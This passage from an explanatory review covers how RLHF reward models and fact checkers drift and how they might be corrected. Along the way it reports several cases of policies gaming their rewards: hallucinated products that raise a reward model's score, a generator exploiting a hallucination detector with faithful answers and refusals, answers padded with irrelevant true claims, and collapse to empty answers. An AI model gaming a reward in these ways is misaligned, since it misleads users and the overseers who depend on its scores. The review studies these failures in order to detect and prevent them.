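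Farran's monitor looks for changes in calibration, so it can detect a model that has become overconfident without becoming less accurate. In 10,000 simulated streams, it raised a false alarm in 3.8% and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 observations for an abrupt change that affected all inputs, but 1,919 for one that began in a small region and spread. The monitor also raises an alarm when calibration improves, so someone has to look at the data to see whether it has improved or worsened.

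Li's method addresses a different ambiguity. When an AI judge monitors a product and the scores fall, the product may have become worse, or the judge may have changed because its provider updated it. Li keeps a fixed set of answers with human labels, called anchors, and regularly has the current judge rescore them. The product can't affect the anchors, so a change in their scores must come from the judge. The method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs where Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge, and in 110 of 120 runs where Li instead gave the judge stricter instructions.

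Anchors would be useful after someone retrains a reward model, but they can't detect drift in a frozen one. A frozen model always gives the same answer the same score, and the human labels on the anchors don't change. If an anchor from 2021 has the answer "China", its old label would keep matching the model's outdated score indefinitely. To find that kind of drift, the operator has to apply the betting test to new answers with new labels.

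Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Farran tested a reward model. Zhang and colleagues used image classifiers, a question-answering model and a telecommunications task, and Farran used synthetic regression data. Li's AI judges come closest because they also score answers, but they follow instructions instead of being fitted to comparisons of answers. The guarantees against false alarms should carry over to reward models if their assumptions hold, but the detection delays may differ.

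### Comparing versions with outside judges

Developers who save checkpoints (copies of the policy at different points in training) can compare each one with the next. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) did this for small policies the size of GPT-2, using 64 prompts and two outside judges, a Claude model and GPT-4o-mini. Each judge rated the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 10. For each prompt, Abahana recorded whether the reward model's score and the Claude judge's score rose or fell between checkpoints.

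| Reward model's score | Claude judge's score | Abahana's name for the change | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | Stable alignment | 100 |
| Rose | Fell | Reward hacking | 127 |
| Fell | Fell | Optimisation collapse | 99 |
| Fell | Rose | Proxy under-alignment | 122 |

In the other 1,472 of the 1,920 cases, at least one of the two scores stayed the same. In one example of reward hacking, the earlier checkpoint answered a question about tax software by naming H&R Block and TurboTax, while the later one recommended two hallucinated products, "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The reward model's score rose from −0.38 to −0.20, but the judges' ratings fell from 6 to 2 and from 7 to 4.

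Many such cases did not show up in average scores. In 3 of the 12 training set-ups, some individual prompts showed reward hacking but no comparison of average scores did, so an operator who kept only the averages would have missed it.

It is unclear how many of the 127 cases are true failures. If the two scores rose and fell independently at random, each row of the table would contain about a quarter of the cases, or 112. Abahana used only one rating per judge for each answer, so some of the changes are probably noise. Counting only changes of at least 0.2 points leaves 86 of the 127 cases. The pattern may also mean that the reward model's scores barely tracked improvements in the answers, but noisy ratings could produce the same data.

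The two judges' ratings also moved in opposite directions in 75 of the 1,920 cases, which averaging them would hide. Abahana treats this disagreement as a separate warning sign, since an apparent improvement may reflect one judge's preferences.

Abahana also tried to predict reward hacking from information available before each change, such as the scores, the answer's length and the reward model's uncertainty. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.82 and caught 79% of the cases, but about five in six of its warnings were false. The test cases came from the same prompts and training runs as the training cases, so the predictor may do worse on other prompts and runs. It could still help decide which answers people should check first.

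### When the labels and the reward model are both wrong

Comparing a reward model with its labels cannot reveal an error they share. Suppose 100 pairs each contain one true and one false answer, and raters prefer the false one in 30. A reward model that agrees with the raters on 90 pairs has a measured accuracy of 90%. Against an answer key, its accuracy would be between 60% and 80%, depending on how many of its 10 disagreements were on pairs the raters judged correctly.

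More labels or a better statistical test would not reveal an error that the raters and the reward model share. Suppose two worlds have identical prompts, answers, ratings and scores, but the correct answer to one prompt is "China" in the first and "India" in the second. Any calculation on that data gives the same result in both worlds, so it can't show which answer is correct. An outside judge helps only if it doesn't share the error.

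*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes two versions of this problem. The blindness is structural if no calculation on the available signals could reveal the failure, and incidental if one could but nobody has set it up. An operator who has only ratings and scores faces the structural version. Bajaj's examples include the New York lawyer who filed a brief in 2023 citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer's review missed them because their names looked real, but a search of a legal database would have exposed them.

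## How can a drifted reward model be corrected?

An operator who finds drift can recalibrate the reward model or retrain it. Recalibration adjusts each score with a formula, without changing the model's parameters. Retraining changes the parameters, usually with new labels. Recalibration needs far fewer labels, but it can correct only the model's confidence, not its ranking of the answers to a prompt.

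### What recalibration changes

Suppose the 2021 reward model scores answers to the population question as 2.0 for "China", 0.5 for "India" and −1.0 for "the United States". The gap of 1.5 between the first two corresponds to 82% confidence, but new labels on a range of questions show that the model is right only 65% of the time at that gap. Dividing every score by 2.42 corrects the confidence, because σ(1.5/2.42) is 0.65.

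| Answer | Original score | New score | Policy's share, original scores | Policy's share, new scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "China" | 2.0 | 0.83 | 78.6% | 54.7% |
| "India" | 0.5 | 0.21 | 17.5% | 29.4% |
| "The United States" | −1.0 | −0.41 | 3.9% | 15.9% |

Any increasing function would keep the answers in the same order, so best-of-N sampling would still select "China".

The last two columns show the best policy under the RLHF objective when β is 1 and the reference model gives each answer equally often. Dividing the scores acts like a stronger KL penalty, so the policy stays closer to the reference model. It gives the outdated answer less often but the absurd one four times as often, because recalibration shrinks the correct differences between scores as well as the wrong ones.

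An operator could use a different divisor for each language or topic, but this would not change the ranking of answers to the same prompt either. A correction that depends on the answer, such as a length penalty, can change the ranking. However, the operator has to know which feature the reward model scores wrongly, and the correction may strengthen another bias, as the length penalty did in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

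Frequent recalibration can also make confidence less stable. Suppose the operator estimates the 65% from 200 comparisons, all with a gap of 1.5. The standard error is 3.4 percentage points, so the divisor could easily fall anywhere between 1.9 and 3.2. Repeating this every week with 200 new comparisons would keep changing the reward model's confidence even if nothing had drifted. Larger samples, or averaging over several weeks, would reduce these swings but also delay the response to real drift.

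### Fresh labels on the current policy's answers

The most direct way to correct the ranking is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model on them. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) is an early large-scale example. Singhal and colleagues cite it among the projects that collected new preferences during training as the policy changed, and add that such projects often chose the timing, data and training objectives ad hoc.

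Their own method, D2PO, makes relabelling a regular part of training. It starts with a policy and a reward model trained on 1,600 comparisons. The policy then writes pairs of answers, the reward model labels them, and the policy learns from these labels through direct preference optimisation. At regular intervals, a trusted source labels a small selection of recent pairs, and both models learn from those labels.

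Most of the policy's training data therefore comes from the reward model, which learns only from the trusted labels. For the task of writing passages with target words, the reward model learned from 5,600 trusted labels, 4,000 of them collected during training, and labelled another 64,000 pairs. A policy trained with a frozen reward model used only 7.8 target words per passage, even though its reward model had learned from 50,000 comparisons. Singhal and colleagues report higher rewards from labels collected during training, though there were far fewer of them.

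Labelling extra pairs with the updated reward model also reduced the number of trusted labels needed. On one invented task, D2PO needed about 100 new trusted labels to reach a reward that took 300 when the policy learned from trusted labels alone. D2PO had no clear advantage on the arithmetic task.

The researchers also tested a version in which the policy served as its own judge, so the judge learned from its own labels as well as the trusted ones. This version failed to converge on two of the four invented tasks and did poorly on a third, but it did best on the fourth. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the noisy labels contaminated the judge.

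D2PO usually selects the pairs with the closest scores for trusted labelling, because these are where the reward model's preference is least certain. This could miss pairs that the model ranks wrongly by a wide margin. The 2021 reward model scores "China" 1.5 points above "India", so an operator who labelled only near-ties might never have that pair checked. Random selection performed about as well in most of the experiments, so including some random pairs should do little harm to performance.

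In a more realistic chat task, GPT-4 supplied 500 labels during training at a cost of $60. Within that budget, D2PO raised the reward more than the other methods. Results on AlpacaEval, a separate test of chat quality, showed no consistent pattern. The trusted labels in these experiments came from fixed rules, GPT-4 or another reward model, so the results do not show how well the method works with human annotators.

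Collecting human labels repeatedly also makes the whole system more complicated and harder to optimise, and keeping the data's quality high over a long period takes significant work (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*). Meta still did this for its character chatbots, and retraining on each new batch restored the reward model's accuracy.

The operator must also decide what to do with the old labels. Meta kept them, which makes sense when only the policy has changed, because a correct judgement of an old answer is still correct. When a fact has changed, the old labels contradict the new ones. Suppose the data contain 300 old comparisons of "China" and "India", 82% of them in favour of "China", and the operator adds 100 new ones, only 10% in favour. "China" still wins 64% of all the comparisons, so the retrained model will still rank it higher.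 Reversing the ranking would take more than 240 new comparisons, or far fewer if the operator deleted the old ones.

### Reweighting the old labels

When only the policy has changed, an operator may be able to retrain the reward model without new labels. Ackermann and colleagues showed that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's answers is generally not the best one for later answers. They propose giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble what the policy writes now. This is importance weighting, a standard statistical technique for estimating an average over one distribution from samples of another.

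Let π₁ be the starting policy and πᵢ the current one. The method multiplies the loss on each comparison by

w = [πᵢ(chosen) · πᵢ(rejected)] / [π₁(chosen) · π₁(rejected)],

where each term is the probability that the policy gives that answer to the prompt. A comparison counts for more if the current policy is more likely than the starting policy to produce both answers.

For example, suppose all answers are short, medium or long. The starting policy writes them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the current policy writes them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. The weight for a pair with one medium and one long answer is (0.3 × 0.6)/(0.3 × 0.1) = 6.

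| Lengths compared | Share of pairs, starting policy | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and medium | 36% | 1/6 | 6% |
| Short and long | 12% | 1 | 12% |
| Medium and long | 6% | 6 | 36% |

The last column matches the mix of pairs that the current policy would produce, and pairs of equal length make up the rest. Suppose people like medium answers best, and the reward model is the crude one from the earlier length example, which can only add or subtract a fixed amount for each word. It learns to add when trained on the original mixture, because most of the informative pairs compare short answers with medium ones. With the weighted mixture, it learns to subtract for each word instead, which is right for a policy that has begun to write too much.

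Weighting cannot supply comparisons that the data lack. In 1,000 comparisons, about 60 would pair a medium answer with a long one, but if the starting policy wrote a long answer only once in 10,000, probably none would. The sampling term in Ackermann and colleagues' error bound reflects this problem. It is proportional to W/√N, where W is the largest possible weight and N is the number of comparisons. If W is ten times as large, it takes a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the term the same.

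With real answers, the weights can become enormous, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If two answers have 50 tokens each and the current policy is 1.2 times as likely to produce each token, the weight is 1.2^100, or about 83 million, so a single comparison could dominate the training set.

Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights in their language experiments by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns 83 million into 1.018. They also replace each weight's denominator with the sum of 90% of the starting policy's probability and 10% of the current policy's. This caps the weight at 10 before flattening and at about 1.002 afterwards. A pair that the current policy is 83 million times less likely to write than the starting policy still has a weight of about 0.98. Because the weights are so close to 1, the reward model trains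 on almost the same data as before.

The full procedure alternates between training the policy and correcting the reward model. After the policy has trained on 100,000 samples, the program computes the weights and retrains the reward model. It then resets the optimiser and the value function (the part of PPO that predicts the expected reward) before policy training continues. The KL penalty now measures distance from the policy at the time of the latest correction instead of from the starting policy. The corrected reward model should be accurate near that policy, so the penalty is meant to keep further training close to it.

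### How much of the gain comes from the weights?

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method mainly on summaries of Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model served as the judge, comparing each policy's summaries with the dataset's reference summaries. A 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate averaged 62.9% over three runs with ordinary PPO and 73.6% with two corrections. Gains were smaller on a chat task, where one policy went from 66.1% to 69.5% and another from 21.3% to 24.5%. The corrections made training on summaries take about a fifth longer.

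A further set of single runs separates some of the changes:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value function and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, one correction | 68.6% |
| Full method, two corrections | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. The weighting accounts for at most the remaining 4.2 points. No run combined the new KL reference with the resets but left out the weighting, so using those two together might explain part of the difference. Chance might also explain part of it, since the standard deviation across the three runs of the main experiment was 2.7 points for ordinary PPO and 1.7 for the full method, although those runs also varied the starting model and the data.

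Another reason for doubt is that the win rate showed no clear trend as the weights got stronger. It ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% across five settings of the weights' exponent, from 0.001 to 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO. If the weights were responsible for most of the gain, raising the exponent thirtyfold should have had a more consistent effect.

Moving the KL reference in stages seems to help beyond letting the policy move further from its starting point. A weaker KL penalty also lets the policy move further, but when Ackermann and colleagues tried a range of values for the penalty weight β, PPO improved but did not match the full method.

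The best evidence for the weights comes from the toy problem, where the researchers used unflattened weights with a very small reward model. Reweighting made the reward model more accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum after three rounds. It is still unclear whether weights strong enough to do this can remain stable for full-length answers.

The Skywork model that judged the summaries had also labelled the training comparisons, so a higher win rate means that the policy matched that model's preferences more closely. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 nano in both roles, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The result therefore does not depend on one particular judge, but neither experiment tested whether the summaries were accurate.

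To use the method, the operator also needs the probability of every training answer under the policy that wrote it, which is rarely available for purchased or public data. The formula also assumes that people's preferences between any two answers have stayed the same. If all the labels date from before 2023, reweighting them won't make the reward model prefer answers that say India has passed China in population.

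### Updating without new human labels

Other methods do use new material, such as the current policy's answers or text from a new group of users, but without human labels. Lang and colleagues' RLP takes its labels from agreement among the policy's own answers. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, which adapts old labels to unlabelled text of a new kind. Huang and colleagues' R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVE, which trains the reward model on its own scores.

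| Method | New information | Source of the added or reused labels | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLP | Agreement among the policy's answers | The most common meaning | Human-judged win rate: 55.1% → 57.4% |
| DIAL | Unlabelled text from the new setting | Old human labels | Accuracy on translated text: 62.1% → 66.1% |
| R2M | The policy's hidden states | The reward model's own ranking | Win rate of an 8B policy: 28.4% → 34.5% |
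| SAVE | The policy's current answers | The reward model's own scores | Average accuracy on six tests: 76.0% → 77.3% |

The gains are on different tests, so they do not rank the methods.

### Agreement as a substitute for labels

The stronger of two versions of RLP samples ten answers to each instruction and uses a small language model to group those with the same meaning. If the largest group contains at least half of the answers, RLP takes that group's highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and a random answer from outside the group as the rejected one. It then retrains the reward model on these pairs and the original human comparisons, and trains a new policy.

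RLP can directly entrench a false belief. If the policy wrongly answers "China" eight times out of ten, RLP creates a comparison in which "China" beats "India". A policy that is wrong 80% of the time on a question will produce wrong labels for it nearly every time.

The synthetic labels were also noisy overall, agreeing with a simulated annotator 59% of the time, compared with 56% when the reward model simply ranked two answers. The preferred answers were longer, averaging 510 characters against 449, so training on the labels could also make the reward model favour longer answers.

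Ackermann and colleagues found no public implementation of RLP, so they built their own for comparison. On summaries, it did worse than ordinary PPO with both policies they tried. On the chat task, it did slightly better with one policy and worse with the other. Some of the difference may come from details of their version.

The other version of RLP adds no labels. It trains the reward model to keep what two answers to the same prompt have in common and discard the rest as superficial. This may remove irrelevant variation in wording. But when one answer is true and the other false, the reward model needs to detect the difference between them, and only the original human comparisons train it to do so.

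### Making new text look familiar

DIAL addresses changes in the prompts or the setting, such as a move from English to Korean. One part of the model, the critic, is trained to distinguish labelled English text from unlabelled Korean text. The rest of the model is trained to predict the preferences in the English data while producing internal representations that the critic can't tell apart across the two languages. If the representations match, what the model learned from the English labels should apply to Korean.

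Wu and Choudhury give a bound for the error ε in the new setting:

ε_new ≤ ε_old + (K/2) · W₁.

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which measures how far probability must move to turn one into the other. K limits how quickly the reward can change with the input. Training is meant to lower both terms on the right.

DIAL worked well when the new setting differed mainly in form. On legal questions in Korean, Thai and Chinese, its accuracy was 66% to 68%, about the same as for a reward model trained on labels in those languages. The results were much weaker when the task was different. Using labelled short arguments, DIAL raised the correlation with human ratings of long student essays from 0.51 to 0.56, while a model trained on labelled essays reached 0.86. Another method that used no essay labels did about as well as DIAL.

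The bound assumes that the same true reward applies in both settings, so DIAL would be a poor choice when facts have changed. If the old text came from 2021 and the new text from 2024, the method would train the model to ignore differences between the two years. The preference for "China" would then carry over to 2024. Any systematic error by the original annotators would also carry over.

Wu and Choudhury's main experiments used fixed changes in language, style or task. An operator could use the current policy's answers as the unlabelled text, but the policy would keep changing while the reward model adapted to it.

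### Training on the reward model's own judgements

R2M gives the reward model a second input, the policy's final-layer hidden states for the answer. An attention layer extracts information from them, and its influence on the score increases during training. After each policy update, R2M treats the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as a new comparison. It updates only the attention layer and the final scoring layer, so it adds little computation.

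The hidden states helped. On the AlpacaEval 2 chat test, adjusted for length, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 34.5% with R2M, 31.0% when the scoring layer was updated without hidden states, and 25.4% when random noise replaced them. R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%, depending on the policy, so training on its own rankings did not make it less accurate overall.

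A reward model can improve on average while a particular error gets stronger. If the reward model ranks "China" highest at 2.0 and "India" lowest at 0.5, R2M records "China" as the preferred answer. The loss on this comparison is 0.20, and training can reduce it to 0.05 by widening the gap from 1.5 to 3. The reward model's confidence in "China", the outdated answer, would then rise from 82% to 95%. The hidden states might counteract this if they contained newer information, but they come from a policy that has been learning from the same reward model.

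The second part of R2M's loss favours scores that make a few answers stand out from the rest. Huang and colleagues argue that this amplifies only real differences in quality, because random errors favour each answer equally often and cancel out over many examples. That argument doesn't cover systematic errors. If a reward model always overrates confident wording, its errors don't cancel out.

SAVE adds a second output to the reward model that predicts the average score of the current policy's answers to a prompt. Training then raises the scores of answers above this prediction and lowers the scores of those below it. At first, training leaves out answers whose scores are close to the prediction, then gradually includes more of them.

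In the population example, if the policy gives "China" and "India" equally often, the average score is 1.25. "China" scores 0.75 above the average and "India" 0.75 below, so SAVE would raise the score of "China", the outdated answer, and lower the score of "India", the correct one. If SAVE initially required 70% confidence, it would leave both answers out because σ(0.75) is 0.68, but it would include them later.

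Wang and colleagues describe the process as a contest in which the policy searches for answers that expose the reward model's weaknesses and the reward model learns to correct them. But the reward model's own scores determine which answers count as good, so an answer it confidently overrates counts as a success. Such training can still help when most of the clear judgements are right, because learning from them may improve the model's judgement of harder cases. The average gain of 1.3 points on six public tests is consistent with that, but it doesn't show whether the training corrects the particular answers a drifted model gets wrong.

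### Limiting the damage between updates

Retraining takes time, and until it is finished the operator may want to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the old scores. One approach is to reduce the reward whenever several reward models trained on the same comparisons disagree. A simple version is

penalised reward = average score − k · (standard deviation of the scores),

where k sets the strength of the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles of this general kind improved the trained policy. One of them, *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Huang and colleagues also cite a method that estimates uncertainty from a reward model's internal representations.

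In the table, three reward models score three answers, and k is 1. The first model happens to overrate repeated headings.

| Answer | Three scores | Average | Penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "China" | 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| "India" | 1.1, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| "India", under repeated headings | 4.0, 1.0, −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.4 |

A policy trained on the first model alone would learn to repeat headings. The penalty prevents this by moving the answer that repeats the heading from second place to last. But it also widens the gap between "China" and "India" from 1.5 to about 1.9. All three models learned from the same old labels, so their scores vary less for the outdated answer than for the correct one.

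Averaging more reward models does not remove an error they share. If each score has a shared error with variance 1 and an independent error with variance 1, averaging five models reduces the total error variance from 2 to 1.2, and adding more models cannot reduce it below 1.

Even when uncertainty penalties work as intended, they can hold back good answers simply because they are unfamiliar, like the conservative reward models in Kang and colleagues' experiments. The operator can use disagreement between reward models to choose answers for labelling, but should also include random ones, because the models may agree on their worst errors.

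## What can be done when the feedback itself rewards false answers?

A reward model can be up to date and still make a policy less truthful. In the earlier example, where 60% of raters prefer a confident false answer to a correct one, collecting new ratings only confirms that preference. If the starting policy gives each answer half the time, training raises the false answer's share to 60% when β is 1 and to 98% when β is 0.1. The developer therefore has to use something other than the raters' preferences to judge which answers are true.

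An AI judge of general quality may also reward false answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared QwQ-32B, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering, with its ordinary counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B. On six sets of factual questions, web searches supported 38% of QwQ's claims and 51% of Qwen's. GPT-4o still preferred QwQ's answers 68% of the time. This may be partly because QwQ's answers contained more supported claims in total (27 versus 22).

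### Checking each sentence against evidence

One alternative is to reward statements that a document supports. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, did this for each sentence of a model's reasoning. They used 2,000 questions that require combining several facts, each paired with relevant Wikipedia passages. A checker model scored a sentence +1 if the passages supported it, −1 if they contradicted it and 0 if they did neither. The reward for the whole output was

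R = (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) + (average sentence score).

Li and Ng also changed how GRPO uses this reward. Ordinary GRPO treats every sentence in an output the same way, but their version reinforces supported sentences and discourages contradicted ones, whether or not the whole output scored above average.

Sentence scores help most on questions that the policy always gets wrong. If all eight sampled outputs end with the wrong answer "China", a reward based only on the final answer is 0 for all of them, so GRPO has no difference to learn from. The sentence scores can still differ, so training can favor the reasoning that the evidence supports.

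After this training, Qwen2.5-7B gave truthful answers to 58% of TruthfulQA questions, up from 38%. On HaluEval-QA, where a model must pick the factual answer from two, its accuracy rose from 48% to 83%. The training data also included 8,000 mathematics problems, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the checker. But a model trained on the same data with only the final-answer reward did worse on HaluEval-QA.

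Li and Ng developed the method because they had found that reasoning models hallucinate more than ordinary ones. The table gives the percentage of truthful or correct answers, with the ordinary model first in each pair. HalluQA is a Chinese test similar to TruthfulQA.

| Ordinary and reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0, 45.2 | 70.6, 51.8 | 59.1, 51.1 |
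| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7, 6.9 | 38.4, 11.6 | 32.0, 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4, 8.8 | 36.7, 14.6 | 12.2, 4.6 |
| GPT-4o, o1 | 59.0, 62.4 | 62.6, 70.2 | 53.1, 56.0 |

The paper blames reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, but the table doesn't fit that explanation well. The two distilled models learned by imitating R1's outputs, not by reinforcement learning, yet they did far worse than their counterparts. OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, did better than GPT-4o on all three tests. Guessing on HaluEval-QA should give about 50%, so a score of 12% suggests that many outputs contained no readable choice.

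The comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with R1 is better evidence. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap between them in long answers, where web searches supported 55% of V3's claims and 45% of R1's. Li and Ng examined 200 questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, and traced most of R1's errors to incorrect reasoning steps. But the reward was not the only difference between the two models' training.

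### True answers that are short or irrelevant

Li and Ng's method needs documents for each question in advance. Chen and colleagues instead used VeriScore, an automatic tool that splits an answer into claims, searches Google for evidence and asks a language model whether the evidence supports each claim. They cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds, fast enough to use during training. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports F of them, the basic reward is

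F / (T + 1).

Under this formula, adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim is more likely to be true than the current value of F/(T + 1). An answer with nine supported claims and no unsupported ones scores 0.90, so a tenth claim has to be more than 90% likely to be true. An answer with 45 supported claims and five unsupported ones scores only 0.88, although most readers would learn more from it.

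The formula has the opposite fault when the policy knows nothing about the subject. "I don't know" makes no claims and scores 0, the same as an answer in which every claim is false. A guess can score higher but never lower, so the abstention threshold is zero.

Answers did become shorter in one stage of the experiment. Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on whichever of ten answers had the highest share of supported claims. The share of supported claims rose from 45% to 56%, but the number per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

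During reinforcement learning, the answers became less relevant instead. In an early run, when asked about Leon Wildes, the policy said that he was an immigration attorney and that few details were available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. To discourage this, Chen and colleagues added 0.1 to the reward whenever a judge preferred the policy's answer to one from the original model. They also tested a bonus for detail, λ · log(1 + F). In the table, GPT-4o's preference is the share of comparisons in which it chose the trained policy's answer over the original model's.

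| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | GPT-4o's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only, F/(T + 1) | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

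The second reward produced the best factual scores but the least useful answers, because the policy padded them with true but general statements that had little to do with the question. The relevance bonus corrected this but slightly reduced accuracy.

That bonus also reintroduces a judgement of overall quality, and the judge can prefer a false answer. At a weight of 0.1, winning the comparison offsets about two unsupported claims in an answer with 20 claims. The bonus did little harm here, since the share of supported claims stayed near 68%, but a larger weight would let the judge's preferences outweigh more errors.

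People did not check any of these results. Chen and colleagues trained the policy with a faster version of VeriScore that uses different models, then used the original for the final measurements. This reduces the risk that the policy merely learned one checker's quirks. But both versions rely on Google search results, so errors in those search results would affect both.

### Exploiting a detector

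Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, show how many loopholes a detector's reward can contain. Their detector decides whether an answer is faithful to a document. To give it difficult training examples, they trained a second model, the generator, to write hallucinations it would often miss. The detector judged each answer ten times, and the generator's reward was the share of misses, or 0 if the detector missed every time.

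The program treated everything the generator wrote as a hallucination. If the generator wrote a faithful answer and the detector correctly accepted it nine times out of ten, the program counted nine misses and gave the generator a reward of 0.9. The generator soon learned to write faithful answers, and none of the ten that the researchers read contained a hallucination.

They then required each answer to either omit the known correct answer or name something absent from both the question and the document. The generator responded with refusals and trivial replies, which omit the correct answer without claiming anything false. After they also penalized these replies, nine out of ten answers were real hallucinations, though ten is a very small sample.

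An ordinary policy would be trained toward the opposite goal, because the developer would reward it for answers that the detector accepts. Empty replies would still earn that reward, and so would any hallucination the detector missed. After three rounds of training, a detector that explained its reasoning caught 72% of hallucinated answers on a standard test. The misses are not random, and a policy can learn to produce the kinds of hallucination that make up the other 28%. A 72% catch rate may therefore not stop the feedback loop, even though removing one in seven approved false answers at random was enough in the earlier illustration.

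### How a fact checker drifts

A fact checker can become outdated in the same way as a reward model. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores answers using a list of facts that a program prepares before training. A list prepared in 2021 would keep rewarding "China" as the most populous country, and so would Wikipedia passages saved that year in Li and Ng's method.

Searching the web for each claim gives the checker newer evidence, but that evidence is not always better. A search on population may return more pages from before 2023 than from after it. Language models may also have written some of the pages, and the checker could then count a policy's own false answer as evidence that the answer is true.

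New topics cause a different problem, because evidence about them is scarce. Li and Ng's checker gives 0 to a sentence that the passages neither support nor contradict, so true statements about last week's election would get no reward. VeriScore's reward treats unsupported claims like false ones, which would train the policy to avoid recent events.

Checkers are also better at some kinds of text than others. After two rounds of training, a smaller version of Yang and colleagues' detector scored 94 out of 100 on long answers to questions but 71 on summaries of CNN news. If an operator's users switched from asking questions to requesting news summaries, the checker would become much less reliable, even though nobody had changed it.

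Retraining the hallucination detector can help, but only if its training examples improve as it does. Yang and colleagues compared detectors trained on hallucinations from an improving generator with those trained on hallucinations from a fixed one. Both groups started with an average score of 82.5 across 11 datasets.

| Source of the training hallucinations | After one round | After two rounds |
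|---|---|---|
| Improving generator | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Fixed generator | 83.3 | 73.6 |

The drop to 73.6 came from further training on stale examples, so it isn't drift in a frozen checker. None of these experiments followed a checker over months as its sources aged. An operator can look for this drift by having people verify a random sample of the checker's recent verdicts, as in an audit of a reward model.

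### Rewarding honest confidence

A policy will still make mistakes on questions where no checker can help, but it can tell users how likely a mistake is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a policy to state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after each answer. The reward was

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer matches an answer key and 0 if it doesn't. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade probability forecasts. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the average reward works out as

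p² − (q − p)².

This is highest when q equals p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct:

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Raising the stated confidence from 70% to 90% adds 0.08 to the reward when the answer is correct but subtracts 0.32 when it is wrong. Choosing the answer most likely to be correct also increases the expected reward, because a policy that reports its confidence honestly receives p² on average, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. The average is 0.49 when p is 70% and 0.09 when p is 30%.

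Both parts of the reward are necessary. Without the correctness term (the first c), a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets the maximum score of 0, while an honest answer with 70% confidence and a 70% chance of being right averages −0.21. When Damani and colleagues trained a policy on the Brier term alone, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

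Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another standard measure, can cause the same collapse. A deliberately wrong answer then gets a higher reward than an honest attempt whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. In a toy task where the policy had to guess the next of five outcomes, the logarithmic version gave an invalid answer almost every time, while the Brier version was right 34% of the time. On real questions, the logarithmic version did not collapse and was only slightly worse.

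In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so uncertainty was often justified. They compared the resulting policy with one trained on correctness alone.

| | Correctness only | With the Brier term |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
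| Calibration error, HotpotQA | 37% | 3% |
| Accuracy, six other tests | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other tests | 46% | 21% |

An error of 21% is still large, so users shouldn't take the stated confidence literally on unfamiliar kinds of question. The policy gave about as many wrong answers on HotpotQA as before, but it got better at marking them as doubtful. An operator can withhold answers below a chosen confidence, with a higher threshold for medical questions than for trivia.

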